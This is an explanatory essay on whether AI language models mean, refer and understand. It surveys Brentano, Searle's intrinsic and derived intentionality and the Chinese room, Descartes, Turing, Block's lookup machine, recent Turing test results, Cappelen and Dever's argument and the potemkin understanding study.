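# Whether AI Systems Can Mean and Refer: Intentionality, Understanding and the Charge of Human Exceptionalism

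## What intentionality, reference and understanding mean, and what is in dispute

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that it will rain tomorrow, for example, is about tomorrow's weather. Jeff Speaks's encyclopedia article *Intentionality* (2007) adds that the name "Saul Kripke" is about the philosopher Saul Kripke, and that the blue stripe on a map of South Bend, Indiana, is about the St. Joseph River. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how anything comes to have this property and whether only minds have it in their own right.

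That argument now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their sentences seem to be about things such as rivers and philosophers, and are often true. Some philosophers conclude that these systems understand what people ask them. Others hold that humans supply all of the meaning, much as they do for a map. Some also suspect that the "intentionality" sceptics deny to machines is just a name for whatever humans can still do and machines cannot, rather than a definite property.

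### Aboutness

The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), which revived a medieval idea to distinguish minds from everything else. Brentano held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, hate or desire, there is something we love, hate or desire. He wrote of this directedness that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it."

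The relation between a thought and its object is puzzling because the object may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example that Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who does not. Brentano wrote in a 1911 appendix that the person thinking must exist but the thing thought of need not, since anyone who correctly denies that something exists is thinking of something that doesn't exist. He came to doubt that aboutness was a relation in the ordinary sense and suggested calling it "quasi-relational" instead. The possibility of thinking about things that don't exist rules out the simplest theories of aboutness. If a thought were about a thing merely because the thing had caused it, nobody could think about Zeus, since he does not exist and so cannot cause thoughts.

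For this reason philosophers distinguish reference from content. Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the particular thing or kind it picks out. Content is, roughly, what the word or thought means. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same animals but differ in meaning, and "Zeus", on the view Speaks describes, has a content but refers to nothing. So a machine's words could have meaning even if they refer to nothing, and whether they refer is a narrower question than whether they mean anything.

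Intentionality means being about something, not doing something on purpose. An intention to finish an article has intentionality because it is about a future action, but beliefs, fears and regrets have it just as much. Whether a chatbot deceived someone deliberately is therefore a different question from whether its output was about anything, although some theories of meaning connect the two by explaining what words mean in terms of what speakers intend.

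### Original, derived and as-if

An obvious objection to Brentano's claim that only minds exhibit aboutness is that names and maps are also about things. The usual reply is that names and maps have derived intentionality, meaning that they owe their aboutness to the minds that use or interpret them. A state has original intentionality if its being about something does not depend on anyone else's interpretation or use.

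John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), explains the difference with three sentences about thirst. In the first, someone who has had nothing to drink all day says "I am thirsty." This reports a real state, which has intentionality because it involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, his term for the original kind. In the second, the owner of a lawn that has gone a week without water says that the lawn is thirsty. The lawn has no desires, so its owner is speaking figuratively, and Searle insists that this "as-if" intentionality is not a kind of intentionality at all. In the third, someone explains that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty." The French sentence literally means this, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is real but derived.

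Searle objects that if we said a lawn was thirsty, even in a modest sense, there would be no place to stop. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and everything that follows a law of nature behaves as if it had some goal, so the whole universe would be mental. This is a good argument against the view that regular behaviour is sufficient for a mind. It has much less force against a theory that requires more, such as internal states that the system has learned to use as stand-ins for things outside it, because stones have no such states.

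Critics who apply the scheme to machines may be claiming that a machine's outputs have only derived intentionality, or that descriptions of its mental states are only figurative, "as-if" talk. Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the first claim by comparing a language model to a thermometer that displays "22°C". The reading is about the temperature because people built and use the device for that purpose, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Searle's own example, a thermostat that people say "perceives" a change in temperature, illustrates the second. A critic of language models may hold both that the sentences on the screen have derived meaning and that talk of the model's beliefs is as-if talk, but one does not follow from the other. The English words a person utters also owe their meaning to a community of speakers,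 so any difference between the person and the model must lie in what produces the words.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets during training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the Transformer, the design on which all modern large models are based. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

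The model then assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. In a series of layers, a mechanism called attention brings information from the preceding text into each vector, so the same token ends up with different vectors in different sentences. The vector for "bat" may start with both animal and sports features, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next token.

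In the first stage of training, the computer runs this calculation on enormous quantities of existing text, where the actual next token is known. The standard penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The computer repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average penalty. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or for the things it is about, and Keshet bases much of his case on this. But the formula determines only how a prediction is scored, not what happens inside a network that has learned to score well.

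After this stage, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Next, people judge which outputs match the behaviour the developer wants, and further training makes such outputs more likely. So-called reasoning models are also trained to produce intermediate tokens before the answer.

Many of the most powerful systems also take in images, audio or video, which they convert into tokens and process along with the words. Many can also use tools. The model outputs a search query or code, other software runs it, and the result returns to the model as further input. An argument that assumes a model has encountered only text therefore doesn't apply to these systems as stated. Keshet thinks it still holds, because models that receive images often make little use of them and describe what the text would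 lead one to expect. That is evidence that the connection to the image is unreliable, but not that there is no connection.

### Four questions about one answer

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, outputs "Austin". One can ask whether the word "Austin" in this output refers to the city, whether the model uses the word to refer to the city, whether anything inside the model represents the city or Texas, and whether the model understands the question and its answer. Writers on the subject often conflate these questions, but the answers can differ.

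The easiest claim to defend is that the word refers. "Austin" is an English name with an established bearer, the answer is true, and a reader who relies on it will end up in the right place. Derived intentionality is enough for this kind of reference. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss one of the more ambitious arguments for the same conclusion. Grindrod adopts the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea that a linguistic form is about something when it does its job by mapping onto the world, and argues that a model's words meet this condition. Freire and colleagues remark that even if Grindrod is right, this does not justify attributing mental properties to the model.

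Whether a model itself refers to anything is a separate question from whether its words do. The word "Austin" on a road sign outside Dallas names the city, but the sign is not a speaker and does not itself refer to the city. Many philosophers think that whether the model is more like the sign or more like a Texan giving directions depends on whether it has communicative intentions. Montemayor, writing about the earlier model GPT-3, denied that it had any, because it had no goals of its own and could not take part in joint activity. Attah has replied that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, which requires only a system of choices with enough freedom in it. Freire and colleagues doubt that a large space of possible outputs is enough, and it is hard to see why it would be, since a shuffled deck of cards also has an enormous number of possible orders.

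There is direct evidence about the internal states. Keller and Eisenmann report that Ameisen and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), followed this calculation through the network. The researchers worked with features, which are patterns of activity across many artificial neurons that each correspond to a single recognisable concept, and mapped how the relevant features feed into one another. They found two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so it is natural to say that something in the network stood for Texas. The evidence is limited because people label the features and the method works only for some kinds of prompt. Freire and colleagues warn more generally that being able to read information off an internal state does not prove that the model uses that information properly.

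Understanding means grasping what words mean, as opposed to just producing the right ones, but people disagree about what that grasp consists of. Keller and Eisenmann cite a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that sorts the rival accounts. On an ability-based account, a system understands if it performs well enough, so the correct answer counts in its favour on this topic. On a model-based account, it must also have adequate internal representations, so the Texas step matters more than the answer. Other accounts require causal knowledge, or a grasp of meaning and truth that comes from dealing with the world, and on these neither the answer nor the Texas step would be enough. Someone could consistently say that the word "Austin" refers, that the model does not refer by it, that a feature in the network represents Texas, and that whether the model understands is still open.

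### The two theses

One disputed thesis is that success with language establishes understanding. In its weak form, success is one piece of evidence for understanding among others, and few people would object. The contested form holds that a system that answers, explains and corrects itself well enough thereby understands, and that no hidden fact about its workings could show otherwise. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, come close to this position. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France, and argue from there that it has a full set of beliefs and desires. They also attack a common objection, which they call the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it does not follow that it is *just* that and has no value. Likewise, the fact that a model predicts tokens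 does not show that it does nothing else.

The reply is sound, but it only removes a bad argument against understanding and doesn't supply one in favour. A sceptic will say that ChatGPT "understands the question" only in the as-if sense in which a lawn is "thirsty". The best-known sceptical argument, Searle's Chinese room, is meant to show that a system could give all the right answers without understanding any of them.

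The other thesis, the charge of exceptionalism, concerns the sceptics themselves. It holds that special human intentionality is a leftover category, which people invoke to keep humans apart whenever machines succeed at something that used to count as a sign of mind. Weatherby's charge of "remainder humanism" is a recent version. The suspicion has some history behind it. Keller and Eisenmann recount that researchers devised the tests SQuAD and GLUE to measure question answering and language understanding, that early Transformer models came close to perfect scores much sooner than anyone expected, and that researchers responded with harder tests, which newer models soon mastered too. Few of these researchers announced that machines now understood language. They may have been moving the goalposts, but it is equally possible that the tests were poor measures from the beginning and that the models'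 success exposed the fault, which would be a good reason to replace them.

These theses are independent. A model might understand nothing even if many of its critics are moved by pride, and a principled line between minds and other things might put machines on the side of minds. An account of the difference between minds and other things that does not mention what machines can currently do would defeat the charge of exceptionalism.

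Searle's distinction looks like a candidate. He was using the term "intrinsic" by 1980, decades before ChatGPT, and he grants intrinsic intentionality to "certain other animals" as well as to people, so he does not reserve it for humans. He also has no need to change his position as machines improve, because he holds that behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. But he defines intrinsic intentionality largely by contrast, as "the real thing" and not its appearance or something borrowed from a user. To apply that definition to an unfamiliar system, one cannot rely on its behaviour and would have to know whether it has the powers by which brains produce conscious states. Searle concedes that nobody yet knows in detail what those powers are.

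## Conversation as a test of understanding, from Descartes to current chatbots

In part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes made a proposal that is older than Searle's and easier to apply, since it only requires talking to the system. At the time, nobody had built a machine that could hold even a simple conversation.

### Descartes and Turing

Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and imitated our actions as closely as possible. He accepted that such a machine might utter words that suited what someone did to it, such as asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place, or crying out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest person can do. He added that it might do some things better than we do but would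 fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that it did not act from understanding.

This prediction depended on a claim about how machines work. Descartes thought that a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in any situation. He concluded that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life. His claim was fair for clockwork but is false of computers. A language model uses the same set of parameters to answer questions about cooking and contract law. The success of chatbots counts heavily against Descartes's prediction, but it could show either that chatbots have reason or that a universal instrument can exist without reason.

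Descartes also applied the test to animals. Magpies and parrots can utter words, he wrote, but they do not show that they are thinking what they say, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He could therefore state a criterion for having a mind without knowing what machines would later do, although he clearly expected only humans to meet it.

The mathematician Alan Turing turned conversation into a formal test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague and proposed replacing it with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became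 standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling them apart after five minutes.

Turing also answered an objection from consciousness, which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised in 1949. Jefferson said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks either. Rather than argue about this endlessly, he said, people follow the polite convention that everyone thinks.

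The reply is too quick, because we have reasons besides politeness for thinking that other people have minds. They have brains like ours and grew up as we did, which is not true of computers. Turing's other reply is better. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine points out that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call such a machine "an easy contrivance". Such follow-up questions do seem to distinguish someone who understands a poem from someone who has only memorised it.

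### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked the view, refined from Turing's, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His counterexample was a machine that could answer every follow-up question from memory alone.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. The number of conversations that two people could type in that time is enormous but finite. A team of programmers writes down all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what an aunt of theirs would say, and stores them in a machine. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. Every reply is sensible because a person thought of it beforehand. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that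 all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

If that is right, sensible conversation is not sufficient for understanding, and it matters how a system produces its replies. Searle reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Block's argument has the advantage that it doesn't require brains to have any special power. He rules out only one way of producing replies, so a machine that worked differently might be intelligent.

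The machine would have to be enormous. Suppose the judge sends thirty messages in the hour and has only ten thousand plausible things to say each time. The machine then needs replies for 10,000³⁰, or 10¹²⁰, different sequences of messages, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, and answered that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely possible machine is enough to refute.

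This is a good reply to those opponents, but it limits what the example proves about real systems. Even a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters has limited storage, so it has to exploit regularities in language and in the subjects people talk about to cope with conversations nobody foresaw. This rules out that it merely looks up stored replies, which is what made Block's machine so obviously stupid, though it does not prove that the model understands.

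A real system can still look up the answers to some questions, especially if they come from a published test. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from research on whether models can keep track of people's beliefs. In a standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so falsely believes it contains chocolate. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as humans on false-belief tasks, but its training text had probably included earlier versions of these tasks. Ullman had already tried a version in which the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were opaque.

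This looks like a small-scale version of Block's machine. However, when Kosinski used forty newly written stories, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Pi and colleagues also found that many of the errors on Ullman's versions disappeared once the story stated what follows from details such as the bag being transparent. The errors seem to have come at least partly from missing knowledge about transparent bags, and not just from repeating a stored answer. Altering a question is a useful check for memorisation, but a wrong answer to the altered question can have other causes.

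### The Turing test in 2025

The fifty years in Turing's prediction passed without a success. In Jones and Bergen (2023), *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, GPT-4 came close, with its best version passing in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for human participants. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each interrogator talked to a single partner and then judged whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, and real humans 67 percent.

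The three-party test is harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen ran this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

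The machines included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, played both with a basic prompt and with one that gave them a persona. If interrogators were guessing, they would choose the machine half the time. The table gives the percentage of games in which they did.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
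|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed the test, and interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people it competed against. Without the persona, the same network was picked half as often, and the prompt probably did not double its understanding of English. The prompt described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much about the world. These instructions mainly affect style, and they also make the model show less knowledge in its replies.

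The interrogators mostly judged style too. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, and the reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were about how their partners wrote. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly, but they argue that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. This does not follow, because if interrogators go by tone and typing habits, a model with the right tone can beat a real student who writes stiffly.

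The result is therefore strong evidence that people cannot reliably identify a chatbot in a short, casual chat. It is much weaker evidence that a chatbot can answer *whatever* anyone says, which Descartes thought no machine could do. Ordinary use, in which people ask chatbots for legal explanations, computer programs and criticism of their essays, is a better test of that ability.

### Cappelen and Dever's argument

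Cappelen and Dever start from this ordinary use. Their argument does not require anyone to mistake a machine for a person, since people who know perfectly well that ChatGPT is a program still say that it understood their question. It has two premises:

1. **Observation.** ChatGPT understands and answers our questions. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
2. **The holistic network.** Mental states come connected. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things also believes them. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason.

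They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They deliberately leave consciousness out of the discussion.

To defend the observation premise, they argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for an appliance, and they put our accuracy well above 99 percent. We also don't need a theory of understanding first. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. They also deny that people are speaking loosely about ChatGPT. Someone who says the refrigerator is angry will take it back if challenged, but someone who says ChatGPT explained how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it.

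The last point shows that people are sincere, but they could still be wrong. The 99 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because until recently almost everything that could converse fluently was a person. A detector that responded only to fluency would have been right nearly every time, and it would now go off for every chatbot, whether or not chatbots have minds. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry and reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies, so we cannot just be detecting human beings. But those creatures usually talk or act much as people do, and developers train language models to talk like people.

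ELIZA is an awkward case for them, since some of its users reportedly thought it understood them. They answer that it fooled people only briefly, whereas millions of people have now talked to modern chatbots at length. Longer conversations do help expose a system that makes conversational mistakes, but they would not expose Block's machine, which makes none.

Cappelen and Dever also answer Block. They claim only that conversation is strong evidence of understanding, not that it *constitutes* understanding, and evidence can be strong even if it might mislead. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him. They are right that a sceptic needs more than an imaginary machine, but a sceptic can point to how developers made the real ones. If someone had trained Jones to stand over corpses holding knives,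 finding him there would be weaker evidence of his guilt. Similarly, fluent answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a system that developers trained to reproduce what people write. They are still evidence, because understanding the subject may be the best way to produce good answers.

The network premise is plausible for people, but whether it applies to ChatGPT depends on what "answer" means. A pocket calculator answers the question of what seven times eight is, and nobody infers that it has beliefs about arithmetic. We can certainly observe ChatGPT answering in this sense, but it doesn't follow that it has beliefs. Belief may well follow if answering requires an intention to tell someone something, but then it is no longer obvious that we can simply observe ChatGPT answering. Cappelen and Dever would say that accepting the inference from answers to knowledge for students and rejecting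 it for Claude is special pleading. They would be right unless there were evidence that abilities which occur together in people occur separately in models.

### What failures show

Much of the sceptics' evidence consists of mistakes made by AI systems. Cappelen and Dever think the sceptics misuse this evidence by treating poor performance as a sign that a linguistic or cognitive capacity is absent, which they call the performance-existence fallacy. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Aliens with perfect recall would be just as unfair if they decided that humans have no minds because we cannot remember what happened 742 days ago.

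The fallacy is a companion to the "just an X" fallacy, the step from "it predicts tokens" to "it only predicts tokens". Sceptics could try to justify that step by claiming that token prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding out of "everything a model does" has assumed what needed proving. That is fair, but insisting that understanding be included would equally beg the question.

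Cappelen and Dever go too far in calling it a fallacy to treat failure as evidence against understanding. By the rules of probability, if a good answer makes it more likely that a system understands, a bad answer must make it less likely, if only slightly. How much less likely depends on what caused the failure. For example, GPT-3 solved about 1 percent of a set of simple block-stacking puzzles, while humans solved 78 percent. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it might be able to plan but have too poor a memory to keep track of the blocks.

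A language model's errors on very easy tasks are harder to explain away. One answer is that our own vision fails on easy tasks when conditions are abnormal. A hollow mask, for instance, looks like a face that bulges outwards, because almost all the faces we see do. Training may likewise have made different conditions normal for a language model than for us. This is possible, but it is a good defence only if someone can say in advance which conditions are abnormal for the model, because otherwise it would excuse any mistake.

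*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors of this kind systematically. It begins by asking why exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will catch the mistake.

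Formally, they let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a human could answer correctly only by having the interpretation *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Exams designed for humans are sure to be valid tests of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as humans.

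To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues took 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then had each model apply the concepts it had defined correctly:

- On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example of the concept, the average "potemkin rate" was 0.55. They doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing, so the models got about 27.5 percent of these questions wrong.
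- When the models had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40 percent of the time.
- They failed equally often when they had to edit something so that it became, or stopped being, an example.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

The researchers also had models produce examples or non-examples of a concept and later classify their own output. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier output in about 32 percent of cases, and those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2 percent. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded the answers. The average inconsistency score was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 means guessing, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. Mancoridis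 and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. Their calculation treats every wrong answer or wrong grade as a misunderstanding of the concept, but some may just be slips.

This is a problem for the network premise. We infer that students understand a concept when they define it well because, in people, good definitions and correct use tend to go together. In these models they went together much less reliably. But no group of humans took the same test, which weakens the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. Plenty of economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. The researchers partly address this by adding correct applications to the keystone, and report that this helped only modestly.

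The models answered more than 70 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would have given 50 percent. That looks more like a partial and unreliable grasp of the concepts than a mere appearance of understanding.

### What newer results change

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and later systems have solved much harder problems. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced mathematics competition for high-school students.

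The organisers set new problems each year, so the models could not simply have looked up the answers. It is no longer plausible that such systems are slightly flexible versions of Block's machine, or that they reason too badly to understand anything.

Many current systems also consist of more than a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a language model as having a second part, the harness, which is code that constructs the model's prompts and calls other software. If the harness leaves out information the model needs, the system may fail at a task the model could otherwise do, which is another reason for Cappelen and Dever's caution about failure. A success may also be partly due to the harness or the other software.

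Mancoridis and colleagues argue that success on hard questions shows understanding only if the system does not fail in ways that people never would, and a mathematics score cannot establish that. Someone would have to repeat their tests on current models, preferably with a group of people for comparison. Mathematics is also a poor test of whether a system knows what its words are about. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language by applying rules to the symbols, without any access to what they mean. A correct proof therefore does not show that the system that wrote it had any more access to meaning than the checker.

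## Searle's Chinese room

John Searle thought that every computer program, like a proof checker, handles symbols without regard to what they mean, and that running a program could therefore never be enough for understanding. To show this, he imagined following a program's instructions himself.

### The thought experiment

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this know, without being told, that he did not eat the hamburger. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants.

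Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle called their view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, along with instructions in English for matching symbols in different batches and handing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, the symbols he hands back "answers", and the instructions "the program". They also give him stories in English and ask him questions about them in English, which he answers as he normally would.

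Searle then supposed that the programmers became so good at writing instructions, and he so good at following them, that nobody outside the room could distinguish his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His Chinese answers would be as good as his English ones, but he would understand only the English stories. A computer running the same program would do only what he had done, so he concluded that it would not understand the Chinese stories either.

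Block's lookup machine shows at most that one very stupid method could produce sensible conversation. Searle's conclusion is much more general, because the instructions in his room could be any program. Van Duijn and colleagues object to his using Chinese, which has 1.3 billion native speakers, as the example of an unintelligible language. His argument does not depend on that choice, since the person in the room could instead be a Chinese speaker who knows no English and follows a rulebook for it.

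### The formal argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

One counterexample is enough here because strong AI makes a claim about *any* system that runs the program. In 1984 Searle gave a broader version:

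1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle calls an operation syntactic if it depends only on the form of the symbols, such as their shapes, and not on what they mean. The room is meant to support the premise that syntax does not suffice for content, since the man can perform every syntactic operation the program requires and still not know what the symbols mean.

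In Scientific American (1990), Searle called the Chinese room argument a "simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue. According to notes in the MIT Open Learning Library, they did not find it obvious that syntax is insufficient for semantics. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce them, but at a frequency far too low to see. Searle may likewise have slowed a process down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

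The example shows that we should not trust our intuition about the room very much. But physicists have a theory that explains why the magnet's waves are invisible, and nobody has a comparable theory of how symbol manipulation amounts to understanding. The Churchlands therefore give us a reason to doubt Searle's premise, though not to think it false.

David Chalmers used a parody to attack Searle's step from a claim about programs to a conclusion about running programs. Recipes are syntactic, syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe does not suffice for making a cake. This argument fails because following a recipe is a physical process that changes the ingredients, even though the recipe itself is only syntax. Running a program is also a physical process, with causes and effects. Searle could answer that a recipe specifies flour and butter, whereas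 the same program can run on silicon chips, water pipes or a man with a pencil. Any effects common to all these cases must come from the program's organisation alone.

Even if the argument is sound, it proves only that running a program is not sufficient by itself for understanding. Searle accepted that brains, which do understand, can also count as running programs. To conclude that Schank's computer understood nothing, he also had to claim that it had nothing relevant besides its program. That may well have been true of a machine that answered questions about hamburgers without ever having had contact with one, but it would have to be checked for each new kind of machine.

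### Does the whole room understand?

The most common reply to Searle's argument, known as the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still would not know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle also complained that his opponents' only reason to credit the system with understanding was that it gave the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right answers show understanding. He added that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks that it understands anything.

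The case of the man who memorises the program does not settle whether anything understands Chinese, because part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Jack Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parts of our brains solve equations to help us catch cricket balls, although most of us could not solve those equations ourselves. David Cole adds that if we asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not be true of Searle or express his beliefs. If the program also answered questions in Korean, and those answers showed different memories and no knowledge of Chinese, there would seem to be two speakers besides Searle. On this "virtual mind" version of the reply, running the program creates someone who understands Chinese and who is not the man.

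Cole's cases show that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle, but they don't show that anyone does. A games console can also run two characters with different memories, and we don't conclude that either has a mind. But to block Searle's proof, his critics need only the possibility that something other than the man understands.

Müller, in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), accepts that Searle's inference from the man to the system is invalid, but thinks that anyone who believes the system understands Chinese must still explain how it could when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. This demand is fair, but it applies to brains as well as computers, since no single neuron understands English and nobody can yet explain in detail how billions of them together do.

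### Robots and simulated brains

In another reply, critics accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but propose putting it inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle pointed out that these critics have already given up strong AI, because they now think understanding requires a connection to the world as well as a program. He also argued that the connection would not help. Suppose some of the symbols that reach the man come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its legs. He doesn't know this, and the symbols are still meaningless to him.

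Jerry Fodor agreed that a program alone was not enough but thought that Searle had dismissed the robot reply too quickly. A man shuffling symbols inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between the robot's states and the world, but that does not show that every link is wrong. Fodor's position fits with externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what the speaker knows. If a state of the robot reliably registers hamburgers and guides what it does with them, an externalist can say that the state is about hamburgers even if the man passing the signals along does not know this. Searle rejected such theories, and his robot example assumes that they are false, because the man's ignorance of what the symbols are about refutes the robot reply only if meaning depends on what he knows.

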